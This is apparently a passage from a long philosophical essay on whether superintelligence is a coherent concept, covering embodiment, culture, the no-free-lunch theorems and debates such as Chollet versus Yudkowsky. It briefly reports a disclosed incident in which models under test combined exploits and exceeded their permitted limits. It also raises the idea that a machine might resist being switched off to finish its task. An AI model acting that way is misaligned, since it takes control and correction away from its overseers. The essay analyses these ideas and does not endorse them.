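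Legg and Hutter therefore reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't give every environment equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that with weights based on simplicity, some learning algorithms are better than others on average. Wolpert objects that such proofs assume a particular set of weights. Both sides are right, since the weights do allow one algorithm to be better than another, but whoever chooses them has to justify the choice.

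Wolpert adds that one must argue that the world's structure suits the algorithm, not just that the world has structure. A world where sunny and rainy mornings alternated would have plenty of structure, and the forecaster who expected change would always be right. Scientists usually choose between prediction methods by testing them on data they have held back and choosing the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the one that does worst would work equally well. Nobody does this, so all scientists rely on an assumption about the world, which Wolpert says no one has managed to state formally.

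The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is better than every other when all possible problems count equally, and that no method can be proved superior without assuming something about the problems. They don't rule out a machine that is far better than people at science, programming and persuasion in the world people live in. They also compare algorithms by the number of inputs tried, so they don't account for how long an algorithm takes to choose those inputs.

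### Software and the machine that runs it

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the trouble with AIXI comes from a deeper mistake. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. A file that plays chess on one computer may be meaningless on another. He calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who thought an immaterial mind moved the body through a gland in the brain. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have put software in place of the mind and hardware in place of the body.

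He writes this as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it and f₃ is the world in which it pursues its goals. The outcome depends on all three, so a claim about how well f₁ performs by itself is subjective. For AIXI, f₁ is the policy and f₂ is the reference machine.

Bennett's alternative treats an agent as part of its environment. He draws on enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On this view, someone who does a sum on paper is thinking partly with the paper. His formal version has four steps.

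1. The environment has possible states, and Bennett represents a fact by the set of states in which it is true.
2. A physical system, such as a particular computer, can embody only a limited stock of these facts, which he calls its vocabulary.
3. A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that would be correct. A policy is a constraint on outputs, and it is correct if it allows exactly the right ones.
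4. A learner sees part of a task and tries to find a policy that will also work for the rest. It should choose the weakest policy that fits, which is the one that leaves the most possibilities open.

Suppose a website has accepted several passwords and rejected several others. One rule that fits all these cases might require at least eight characters, and another might also forbid the letter "z". The first rule is weaker, because it allows everything the second allows and more. It is also shorter, but a rule's length depends on the language it is written in, so Bennett prefers weakness, which depends on what the rule allows. He argues that the weakest correct rule is the most likely to work in new cases, and that a system with the best possible vocabulary and the weakest correct rule would be as intelligent as anything can be. No finite system could reach this limit, so he expects artificial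 general intelligence to be "safer, but more limited" than other theorists supposed.

Bennett is right that a program has no abilities by itself, but people who fear or hope for superintelligence can attribute the abilities to the whole system, including the program, the computer and its connections to the world. A chess computer wins or loses games even if no one can say how much its software contributed.

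Bennett's own measure also depends on choices. He gives every task in a vocabulary equal probability, arguing that nothing in the environment favors one goal over another, but a different vocabulary would contain different tasks. His conclusion about safety is weaker still, because a machine could fall far short of an unreachable limit and still be far above people, who also fall short of it.

### General or universal

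In December 2025, two AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that it is specialised and dismissed the idea of general intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "extremely general".

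LeCun and three colleagues responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). According to them, Hassabis and Musk believe that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that people never have enough. With a finite memory and lifespan, a person can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is better than almost any other person, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

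The distinction between general and universal intelligence is sound. A general store doesn't sell everything, and human intelligence can likewise be general within limits, although Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction. Someone who can learn plumbing, Portuguese and contract law has general intelligence in a useful sense, even if she can't solve most computable problems. But what the brain could do with unlimited memory is a poor test of generality, because an old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program.

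LeCun's position is compatible with the concept of superintelligence. If people are narrow specialists who are bad at chess, much greater intelligence is probably possible.

### Speed of learning as a measure

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of generality. They define it as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar proposal, but they object to his calling such intelligence general and using humans as the benchmark.

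Some critics reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. But a measure can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it, just as physicists can express a car's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but their main argument is about resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common, but someone who studies algebra, for example, becomes better prepared for physics, economics and engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and do harm when they compete.

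Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. Like Kelly, they expect a specialist to do either job better than a general system, unless the general system contains specialised parts. This exception is large, because a machine that contained thousands of specialists and sent each job to the right one could still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

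Comparing systems by how fast they learn still requires weighting the tasks. One system might learn languages in a day and board games in a month, while another does the reverse. Speed also depends on what a system already knows. A Spanish speaker, for example, learns Italian faster than Mandarin. Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to say what makes a task useful.

Taken literally, the paper's definition is also impossible to satisfy, because humans can already play games like noughts and crosses perfectly, and no system can do better. The paper's summary requires only that a system learn to exceed humans at anything "important" that they can do. That avoids the contradiction, but someone then has to decide which tasks are important.

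## Whether intelligence depends on a living body

The agents in Legg and Hutter's definition receive observations and rewards, but they have no bodies and nothing can injure them. Bennett objected that software does nothing until hardware runs it. Other critics think anything intelligent must have a body, or even be alive. If they are right, a superintelligence that exists only as a program may be impossible, or the idea of one may be meaningless.

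People who connect intelligence with bodies make at least three claims.

- **Bodies shaped human concepts.** People think as they do partly because they have hands, get hungry and walk upright.
- **Intelligence requires bodily contact with the world.** Nothing could become intelligent without sensing its surroundings and acting on them.
- **Only living things can be intelligent.** The word applies only to creatures that have something at stake, such as staying alive.

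The claim about human concepts is compatible with any kind of machine, since a mind without a body might have different concepts. If intelligence requires contact with the world, engineers would have to give a superintelligence sensors and a way to act, which might make it harder to build without making it harder to describe.

Only the claim about living things challenges the concept of superintelligence itself. If it is true, "intelligence" is context-bound and applies only to living things. Calling a program superintelligent would then be like calling a dehydration meter extremely thirsty. The meter may detect a lack of water better than any person can, but it isn't thirsty, and making it more accurate wouldn't make it thirsty.

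### Concepts that come from having a body

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi 2026) reviews the evidence that bodies shape thought. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts out of physical experience. People "grasp" an idea as they would an object, and they think of "more" as "up" because piles get higher as they grow. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who had lost the bodily signals that normally influence decisions. They could still reason logically but consistently made poor choices.

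Language models are trained mostly on text, so they offer a partial test of what a body contributes. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that have little to do with the senses, such as how positive a word is. They were further apart on how people see, hear or smell a thing, and furthest apart on which parts of the body people use to deal with it. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on the visual qualities.

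Models do better with the layout of the world. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that a simple linear calculation can extract places and dates from language models' internal representations. It also cites programs that learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual material alone. The difference is not surprising, because people often write about where Paris is but rarely describe what their legs do when they climb stairs.

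Bakshi points out that robots don't remove the difference. Some recent systems learn from recordings of real robot movements, but they start from a model that has already learned from internet text and pictures what "cup" and "gently" mean. A child handles cups for months before learning the word. Bakshi, who works for a law firm and relies on other people's experiments, concludes that bodily experience provides "cognitive structures not achievable through linguistic training alone". But Bakshi also says that the claim that a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent "goes beyond the available evidence".

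This seems the right conclusion from the evidence about concepts. In the experiments, models without bodies differed from people, most of all in what they learned about movement. That difference doesn't prove that such a model must do worse at chemistry or law, where it might reach the same answers in a different way.

### Dreyfus and skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people usually deal with the world through practical skill, which Dreyfus called skilled coping, and only occasionally by reasoning about it.

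1. Beginners follow explicit rules. A learner driver might change gear whenever the car reaches a certain speed.
2. Experts mostly don't. An experienced driver hears and feels when to change gear, often while talking about something else.
3. Experts are not just applying the rules faster. The rule about speed has exceptions, such as steep hills and icy roads, and any rule about the exceptions has further exceptions.
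4. People escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and years of practice, which make the relevant features of a situation stand out to them.
5. A program that stores facts and applies rules has none of these, so it cannot cope with everyday situations.

This was a good objection to the AI of the time, when researchers tried to write down common sense as a long list of facts and rules. It applies less well to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus recognised the difference but doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared their needs and kind of body.

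That may be true, but a machine doesn't have to generalise as people do to outperform them. A self-driving car doesn't have to pick out the same features of a scene as a human driver, as long as it stops for a child who runs into the road. Chess programs beat every human without anything like a grandmaster's feel for a position. Dreyfus could answer that the rules of chess settle in advance what is relevant, whereas a kitchen or a courtroom has no such rules. His argument then becomes a prediction that machines will do badly in open-ended situations. That prediction could turn out true or false, so it doesn't show that "a machine that copes better than people" is meaningless.

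Ma and Narayanan credit Dreyfus with a different objection, that the physical world contains more information than symbols can convey. They reply that digital recordings can capture continuous signals. According to the sampling theorem, a signal can be reconstructed exactly from separate measurements taken at a rate of at least about twice its highest frequency. They add that human senses also have limited resolution, and that images and sound provide information that text alone leaves out. These replies address the amount of detail but not its relevance. Even with a perfect recording of a busy kitchen, a cook would still have to know that the sound of a pan about to boil over matters more than the thousand other sounds.

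### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback), criticized the idea of superintelligence itself in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, a commentary on Chalmers's argument. The title refers to a philosophers' thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank. Heylighen argued that intelligence develops through constant, detailed interaction with the world, using senses and muscles. In his view, a program that redesigned itself in isolation would have nothing to correct its mistakes, so it couldn't become superhuman however many times it tried.

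Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence could arise, but only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. The people's bodies give the network the contact with the world that an isolated program lacks.

Heylighen also needs a coherent concept of superhuman intelligence, because he predicts where it will appear. His Global Brain closely resembles what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. His argument gives good reason to think a superintelligence would need a great deal of contact with the world, but it is less clear why people would have to provide that contact. Cameras, laboratory instruments and robot arms also exchange information with the world, and few developers now propose to isolate a system from the outside world.

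Chalmers replies that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". His argument applies equally to a robot that lives among other intelligent systems. Alternatively, programmers who emulate a brain could also emulate its body and its physical and cultural surroundings. He guesses that this would add about a century to the time needed to emulate a brain, and admits that his estimates are not science.

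Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, arguing that values need a rich environment. Chalmers answers that, if so, an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

Chalmers's reply defeats the claim that superintelligence is impossible because computers lack bodies, since someone can try to give a computer a body. But in this version of the argument, the intelligence that grows belongs to a system with a body, surroundings and companions. Chalmers doesn't defend an intelligence that would stay the same outside any context, so a forecaster who relies on one cannot appeal to his reply.

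The reply may also imply a slower explosion. A program can rewrite its code in seconds, but a robot that learns by dropping cups has to wait for each cup to fall. Simulation would avoid the wait if the simulated cups behaved like real ones. Bakshi cites Peng and colleagues, who trained robot controllers in simulations with randomly varied physics and found that the skills still transferred imperfectly to real robots. If each generation of machines needs new experience of the real world, each generation takes time, even when its designers are very intelligent.

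### Grounding without a body

If Ma and Narayanan are right, Chalmers didn't need to offer a body. In their view, intelligence requires grounding, the link between symbols and the things they are about, and a body is only one way to get it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad introduced the problem of grounding with the example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar words, so the learner never connects the word for "horse" with actual horses.

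They collect five well-known definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and conclude that a system satisfies all five if it has four properties. They then ask what each property requires.

| Property | Does it need grounding? | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone don't make one state better than another | No |
| Prediction | No, since language models predict text from statistical patterns | No |
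| Understanding causes | Yes, because an agent must act and observe real consequences | No |
| Learning from experience | Yes, because something outside the system must show which results are good | No |

Their example is a program that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It sells small pieces of software and fixes other people's code, keeps track of which work pays best, and does more of that. The internet gives it consistent feedback, since a customer either pays or doesn't. A cooperative human transfers the money and passes checks designed to keep bots out, but contributes no ideas.

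The example shows that an agent could achieve something difficult without a body of its own, but not that it could do so if nobody had a body. The customers want software because they live in the physical world, and the helper has the bank account. Ma and Narayanan's conclusion also depends on which properties they chose, as they acknowledge. Someone who included physical skill in the definition would reach the opposite conclusion.

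Part of the disagreement is about the word "embodiment". *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2025 workshop whose participants hypothesised that general intelligence requires embodiment. But they count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their environment. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space. A simulated animal in a simulated forest would therefore be embodied under the workshop's definition but not under Ma and Narayanan's, even if both groups agreed about everything the animal does.

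Fellous and colleagues argue partly that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This is weak evidence, because every agreed example is also an animal made of cells, and nobody would conclude from this alone that intelligence requires cells. Ma and Narayanan likewise argue that the intelligent things that happen to exist are weak evidence that intelligence requires a living body.

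Ma and Narayanan are less convincing about physical intuition, such as the sense of how hard to grip an egg. They say that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without it, and that a machine could in theory learn it from images and sound. But they concede that having a body may be "the only tractable way to model physical intuition". This hardly affects whether a program can be intelligent, but it matters more for superintelligence, which must outperform people in virtually all domains of interest. Surgeons, cooks and mechanics rely on physical intuition every day, so a program that lacked it might be intelligent by Ma and Narayanan's definition but not superintelligent by Bostrom's.

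### Having something at stake

Someone who thinks that only living things can be intelligent would not be satisfied by sensors or customer payments. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that living is itself a process of cognition. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, without anyone having assigned those values. A thermostat, by contrast, has a target temperature only because someone chose one, and it loses nothing if the room gets cold. On this view a chess program is like the thermostat, because winning doesn't matter to it.

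Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". Living things became intelligent because staying alive in a changing world is hard, and a hard enough goal in a complicated enough digital world could also produce intelligence. They add that an algorithm could be intelligent without caring about anything.

This is a plausible account of how intelligence might arise, but it doesn't address what Maturana and Varela thought was special about life. They could grant that a difficult goal produces impressive behaviour and still say that the goal belongs to the programmer. They would then be disputing whether intelligence includes caring about the outcome, which no experiment on behaviour could settle.

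Superintelligence can be defined without answering this question, because Good, Bostrom and Chalmers all describe it by what a system can do. If someone insists that "intelligence" belongs only to living things, a forecaster can drop the word and predict a machine that designs better medicines and wins more arguments than any person. The prediction and any danger remain just as clear. The dehydration meter is a different case, because people usually care about the feeling when they talk about thirst but mostly care about the bridge when they hire an engineer to build one.

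But a forecaster who defines superintelligence by performance alone can't assume that it will try to preserve itself just because intelligent animals do. Animals fight to stay alive because their lives are at stake. Expecting the same of a machine requires a separate argument, for example that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

The claim about living things also doesn't exclude every machine. Fellous and colleagues suggest that robots with mechanisms for sensing painful and pleasurable stimuli could develop artificial emotions. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own joints would have something to lose, at least in an ordinary sense. Whether that is enough depends on whether a thing must be alive for anything to matter to it. If it must, then because an emulated animal that runs out of food starves only in the emulation, Chalmers's proposal to emulate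 a body won't help either.

### Intelligence in a situation

Whether something counts as intelligent can also depend on context without depending on whether it is alive. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, treats intelligence as a "thick evaluation" of behaviour. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and judges. To call a firefighter courageous, for example, is to say that she faced danger and to approve of how she did it. On Klotz's view, people who call a system intelligent are judging how it handles particular situations, not identifying a quantity inside it.

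If Klotz is right, "far more intelligent than a human" is incomplete until someone says in which situations. This doesn't make superintelligence incoherent, because a machine could handle nearly all the situations people care about better than people do, just as it could be better at nearly every ability. Klotz calls *Homo sapiens* the most generally intelligent species "by any reasonable measure", so he evidently thinks comparisons across many situations make sense.

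Klotz's main argument is about whether intelligence is valuable. He thinks the common assumption that it is the best thing evolution ever produced, since humans dominate the planet, rests on judging every species by what humans happen to be good at. He proposes asking instead how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000, so the crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long.

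Mass extinctions provide further evidence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. The evidence from living animals is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period, but mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

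Klotz adds that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, because it produced nuclear weapons and may produce engineered pandemics. He expects even a well-aligned AI, one that pursues the goals people intend, to inherit this problem.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not entirely fair, because they are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Klotz acknowledges other limits, including survivorship bias. Horseshoe crabs are famous because they lasted, while countless other unintelligent lineages died out. He also grants that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid.

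The evolutionary record weakens the common inference that because intelligence made humans powerful, more of it must be good for whoever has it. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is incoherent or weak. Nuclear weapons are evidence that general intelligence brings enormous power, even if not the ability to use it safely.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related complaint about the word "superhuman", which she takes to mean "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and hopes as people do, only more intensely. Nobody calls a rocket superhuman for flying or a forklift superhuman for lifting. In her view, current AI systems have no feelings and no sense of their place in the world, so calling them superhuman makes sense only if "human" is reduced to mean a thing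 that completes tasks.

In September 2023 Vallor put this to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who warns about superhuman AI and defines it as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor found the question irrelevant. She allows that brains may carry out some kind of computation, but she objected to describing everything people do as a task, since someone who treats playing with a child as a problem to solve efficiently is "doing it wrong".

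Vallor is right about "a superhuman", but "superhuman" often describes a single ability. Saying that a hydraulic press has superhuman strength doesn't insult anyone, and Vallor distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman. Bengio's warning depends only on the claim about abilities, as she partly concedes when she agrees that powerful and unreliable systems are dangerous.

Her argument is stronger against the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". Forecasters usually list science, strategy and persuasion, where people can score the results. If they leave out friendship and play because nobody can score them, the machine covers "virtually all" domains only because the list is short. OpenAI's charter is more explicit about this limit, since it defines artificial general intelligence only by "economically valuable work".

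Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology, argues in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that people mistakenly give machines human traits and then imagine those traits enlarged far beyond the human level, whereas Vallor accuses people of shrinking humans to fit machines. Rao calls these "pseudo-traits" and considers them philosophical nonsense, though he grants that they may point to something real. He connects them with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is something it is like to be a bat. Rao thinks there could be something it is like to be a machine only if the machine had rich experience of a world, and he doubts that more computing power can replace such experience.

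A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, objected to Rao that what it is like to be something has very little to do with why people fear AI. The objection is fair if superintelligence is defined by performance, since a program could break into a power station whether or not it had any experiences. But Rao's charge does apply to forecasts in which the machine resents its makers or longs for freedom, because those motives come from creatures that can suffer, and a machine wouldn't acquire them just by becoming better than people at mathematics.

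## Whether intelligence depends on society and culture

Someone who grew up with a healthy body but no other people would never learn to read, do algebra or argue a case in court. Some critics of superintelligence infer that most human ability belongs to societies, so a single brilliant machine could do much less than forecasters expect. Others make a stronger claim, that understanding consists in taking part in a society, and that a machine can't do this just by computing more. Chalmers replies that culture can be built into AI. This may answer the weaker claim, but it answers the stronger one only if culture is the kind of thing a designer can put into a machine.

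### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Nine days later, Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. They disagreed about whether self-improving AI would rapidly surpass people, but part of the disagreement was about what "intelligence" means.

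Chollet argues that every intelligence is specialised, with human intelligence specialised in being human just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems and concludes that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some of the essay's criticisms valuable, but called the appeal to those theorems "not a promising sign".

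Yudkowsky replies that in the real world, some abilities are more general than others. Suppose a device has produced the sequence heads, tails, tails four times in a row, and someone wants to know the chance that heads comes next.

- A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance still gives 73%. It works well for only one kind of coin.
- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which is 5/14, or about 36%. It can learn how biased any coin is, but it can't detect a repeating pattern.
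- A person notices the pattern and is almost certain of heads.

Each method works on more kinds of sequence than the one before. None would work in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future, but ours isn't like that. Similarly, Yudkowsky says, people can solve a wider range of problems than octopuses can, wide enough that people have walked on the Moon.

This exchange is about meaning, and Yudkowsky has the better argument. He ranks a person as more general than Laplace's rule but doesn't say by how much, and his ranking holds only for environments like those in the real world. Intelligence depends on context in that sense, but the context is the whole physical world, where a superintelligence would also have to work.

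Chollet next argues that surroundings limit what a brain can do. Children who grow up without human company never acquire language. A gifted person ten thousand years ago had no writing and probably spoke one language with a small vocabulary. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances, so he sees no reason why a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve much more than a clever person.

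Yudkowsky says he knows of no major writer in the field who thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. He asks how much experience a mind needs, and gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played Go far better than any human after three days of practice against itself. Children may need company only because it was reliably present during human evolution, just as the visual system needs light to develop. Yudkowsky also thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from people with high IQs, since nobody's brain is a hundred times larger than average. Similarly, studying the cleverest chimpanzees wouldn't have shown that humans could never build rockets.

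Both men accept that a mind needs some experience, but they disagree about how much. Yudkowsky is right that "some" doesn't mean "a lot". But Go is a convenient example, because a program can play millions of games and work out who won each one, while nobody can run a million trials of a cancer drug in three days.

Chollet also argues that most human ability lies in civilisation, including its books, computers and scientific methods. He says no individual person could create a superhuman AI, though billions of people working over centuries might. He infers that no individual AI will create one better than itself either. Yudkowsky answers that individual systems sometimes go far beyond what civilisation has achieved, as Deep Blue did at chess. He adds that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together on an online forum.

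The Kasparov game is weak evidence about civilisation. A crowd can't easily divide up the choice of a chess move, but it can divide up the design of an aircraft. And because engineers and chip factories made Deep Blue possible, Chollet could credit its victory to civilisation. Yudkowsky avoids this dispute over credit by saying that the word "individual" makes no difference, since a hundred agents that pursue goals coherently have the same effects as one. That leaves the factual question of whether a machine could do alone what now takes millions of people, which the limits of a single human brain don't settle.

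Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. He gives science as an example, and thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He argues that when one part of a system improves, other parts limit the overall gain. In science, as knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training and specialize more narrowly.

Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science hasn't sped up recently, but he blames human bureaucracies. He cites the growth of the world economy against Chollet's more general claim that no complex system grows exponentially. This example refutes the general claim but not the claim about science, since the economy could grow exponentially while science progressed linearly.

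Chollet's best point is about bottlenecks, and Yudkowsky partly concedes it. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold and guesses that progress might be only fifty times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. That would still fit fifty years of progress into one. This exchange is about rates of growth and has no bearing on whether superintelligence is a coherent concept.

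### What Chollet holds now

Chollet still lists the essay on his website, with a summary attributing the idea of an intelligence explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and self-improving systems. Aaronson and Yudkowsky both give the title as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", so he seems to have softened the title. In an undated interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but repeats that it leads to new bottlenecks instead of an explosion.

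He seems less committed to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. On his website, he lists algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction, "i.e. general intelligence", as a main research interest. According to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024), he thought that large language models would never be truly intelligent but that other kinds of AI might be. These views are consistent with the essay if in 2017 he was rejecting only the idea of a mind equally good at every possible problem. Someone with these views can think superintelligence is conceivable and still expect it to arrive slowly.

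### Language games

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the stronger claim that a machine could not acquire understanding by becoming more capable. He starts from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared speaking to playing games. On this view, words have meaning only within activities whose participants share standards for using them correctly.

1. Following a rule involves more than behaving in a way that fits it. A machine may have given the right answer to every sum so far, but its answers also fit countless other rules that differ from addition on larger numbers.
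2. Nothing inside the machine determines which rule is the correct one. That takes a practice in which people check, correct and justify one another's answers.
3. Understanding and judging also belong to such practices. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and which she may have to defend. (Fenoglio takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom.)
4. A language model takes on no commitments. People decide whether its output is correct, people answer for the consequences, and output that nobody takes up has no standing.
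5. This would be equally true of a much more powerful model, so more computation cannot by itself produce understanding or judgement.

In the same way, someone who kicks a ball between two posts in an empty field hasn't scored a goal, however well they kick it, because no match is being played.

Fenoglio concludes that thinking AI could replace human intelligence is a category error, and that the two cannot share a scale "without distortion". In the terms used for the four charges, he thinks intelligence is context-bound. He points out that aeroplanes fly without being birds, but this comparison counts against him, because aeroplanes also fly faster than birds and measuring both by speed distorts nothing. Bostrom's definition compares performance, so it could apply to a machine even if every step of Fenoglio's argument is right.

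Fenoglio thinks software without understanding can still get beyond human control, and that responsibility stays with the people who deployed it. He discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models taking a test combined unforeseen exploits and exceeded their permitted limits before anyone stopped them.

The argument matters more in domains where doing the task requires a particular social or legal standing. A program might predict sentences better than any judge, but it can't sentence anyone, because only someone who holds the office can do that. It also can't give sworn testimony or accept an apology on a victim's behalf. A forecaster could treat these as exceptions allowed by the phrase "virtually all domains", or could say that only the cognitive part of judging counts. Both answers preserve the concept of superintelligence, but they leave out some of what people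 mean by good judgement.

### What would count as taking part

Functionalists hold that the role something plays makes it a belief or a judgement, whatever it is made of. They can agree with Fenoglio that judging requires a practice and reply that a machine could join one. People depend on such practices too, since a human brain on its own can't pass sentence or score a goal.

Fenoglio's criterion for joining is that other participants can challenge what one does and impose sanctions, and that one bears the consequences of losing their trust. He says no behavioural test could establish that a system meets this criterion, because it concerns the system's position among others, not its abilities. He rules out a machine gaining such a position through its own capability, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

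Institutions already give roles to things that aren't human. A company, for example, can sign a contract, and a customer can sue it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that a courtroom works because roles such as judge and attorney are well defined, whoever fills them. One can imagine an AI auditor that has to justify its findings to the firms it audits, pays for its mistakes out of its own funds and loses its licence if it makes too many.

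Such an auditor would face challenges and sanctions, but it is less clear that it would bear the consequences, because a fine hurts a company only through the people who own it or work there. If nothing mattered to the auditor, taking its money might not punish it. The functionalist would then have to answer the people who think only living things have something at stake.

Machines might also form practices of their own. Fenoglio cites Ashery and colleagues, who found that language models developed shared conventions by interacting. He denies that these conventions are norms, because he thinks their standing depends on people at some later stage. But if people create norms by correcting one another, he needs a further reason why machines that did the same could not, and saying that humans must be involved somewhere assumes the answer.

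### Large models as cultural technologies

A less sweeping view is that today's AI models are the wrong sort of thing to call minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Print lets people use information that others have gathered. Markets condense information into prices, so someone buying copper can ignore almost everything about how people mine it. Large models condense the text and images people have made, and let others use the information in them. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

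Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind (2025). In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a category error to regard large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

This description of where the models' knowledge comes from is helpful, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is incoherent. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents learn about a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. They think existing artificial systems are very far from doing this as people do, but see "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system never could, since human brains can.

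The contrast between a technology and an agent is also less sharp than they suggest. Developers now build large models into programs that plan work, run experiments and react to the results for days at a time. Such a program still draws on what people have written, but so does a scientist who learned her subject from textbooks.

### Growth in intelligence as a social process

The sociologist James Evans, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, does expect an intelligence explosion. With Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, he argues that it will be "plural, social" instead of a single mind improving itself. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people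 working with even larger numbers of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.

Evans and colleagues also draw evidence from individual models. They report that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, often resembles a debate among people with different views. Strengthening the debate made the models more accurate. Rewarding models only for correct answers also made their reasoning more conversational.

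These results suggest that argument helps reasoning, but they don't show that many minds are better than one. A single model that can hold the debate internally may not need a society around it. The historical pattern is also suggestive, but everyone in it had a human brain, so it can't show what would happen if the brains changed.

Bostrom's concept of collective superintelligence, a system made up of many smaller intellects, already allows for this kind of growth. If Evans and colleagues are right about the future, the network of people and machines they describe could become a collective superintelligence. The cultural technologies that Farrell and colleagues describe would help hold the network together, even if none of its models were agents.

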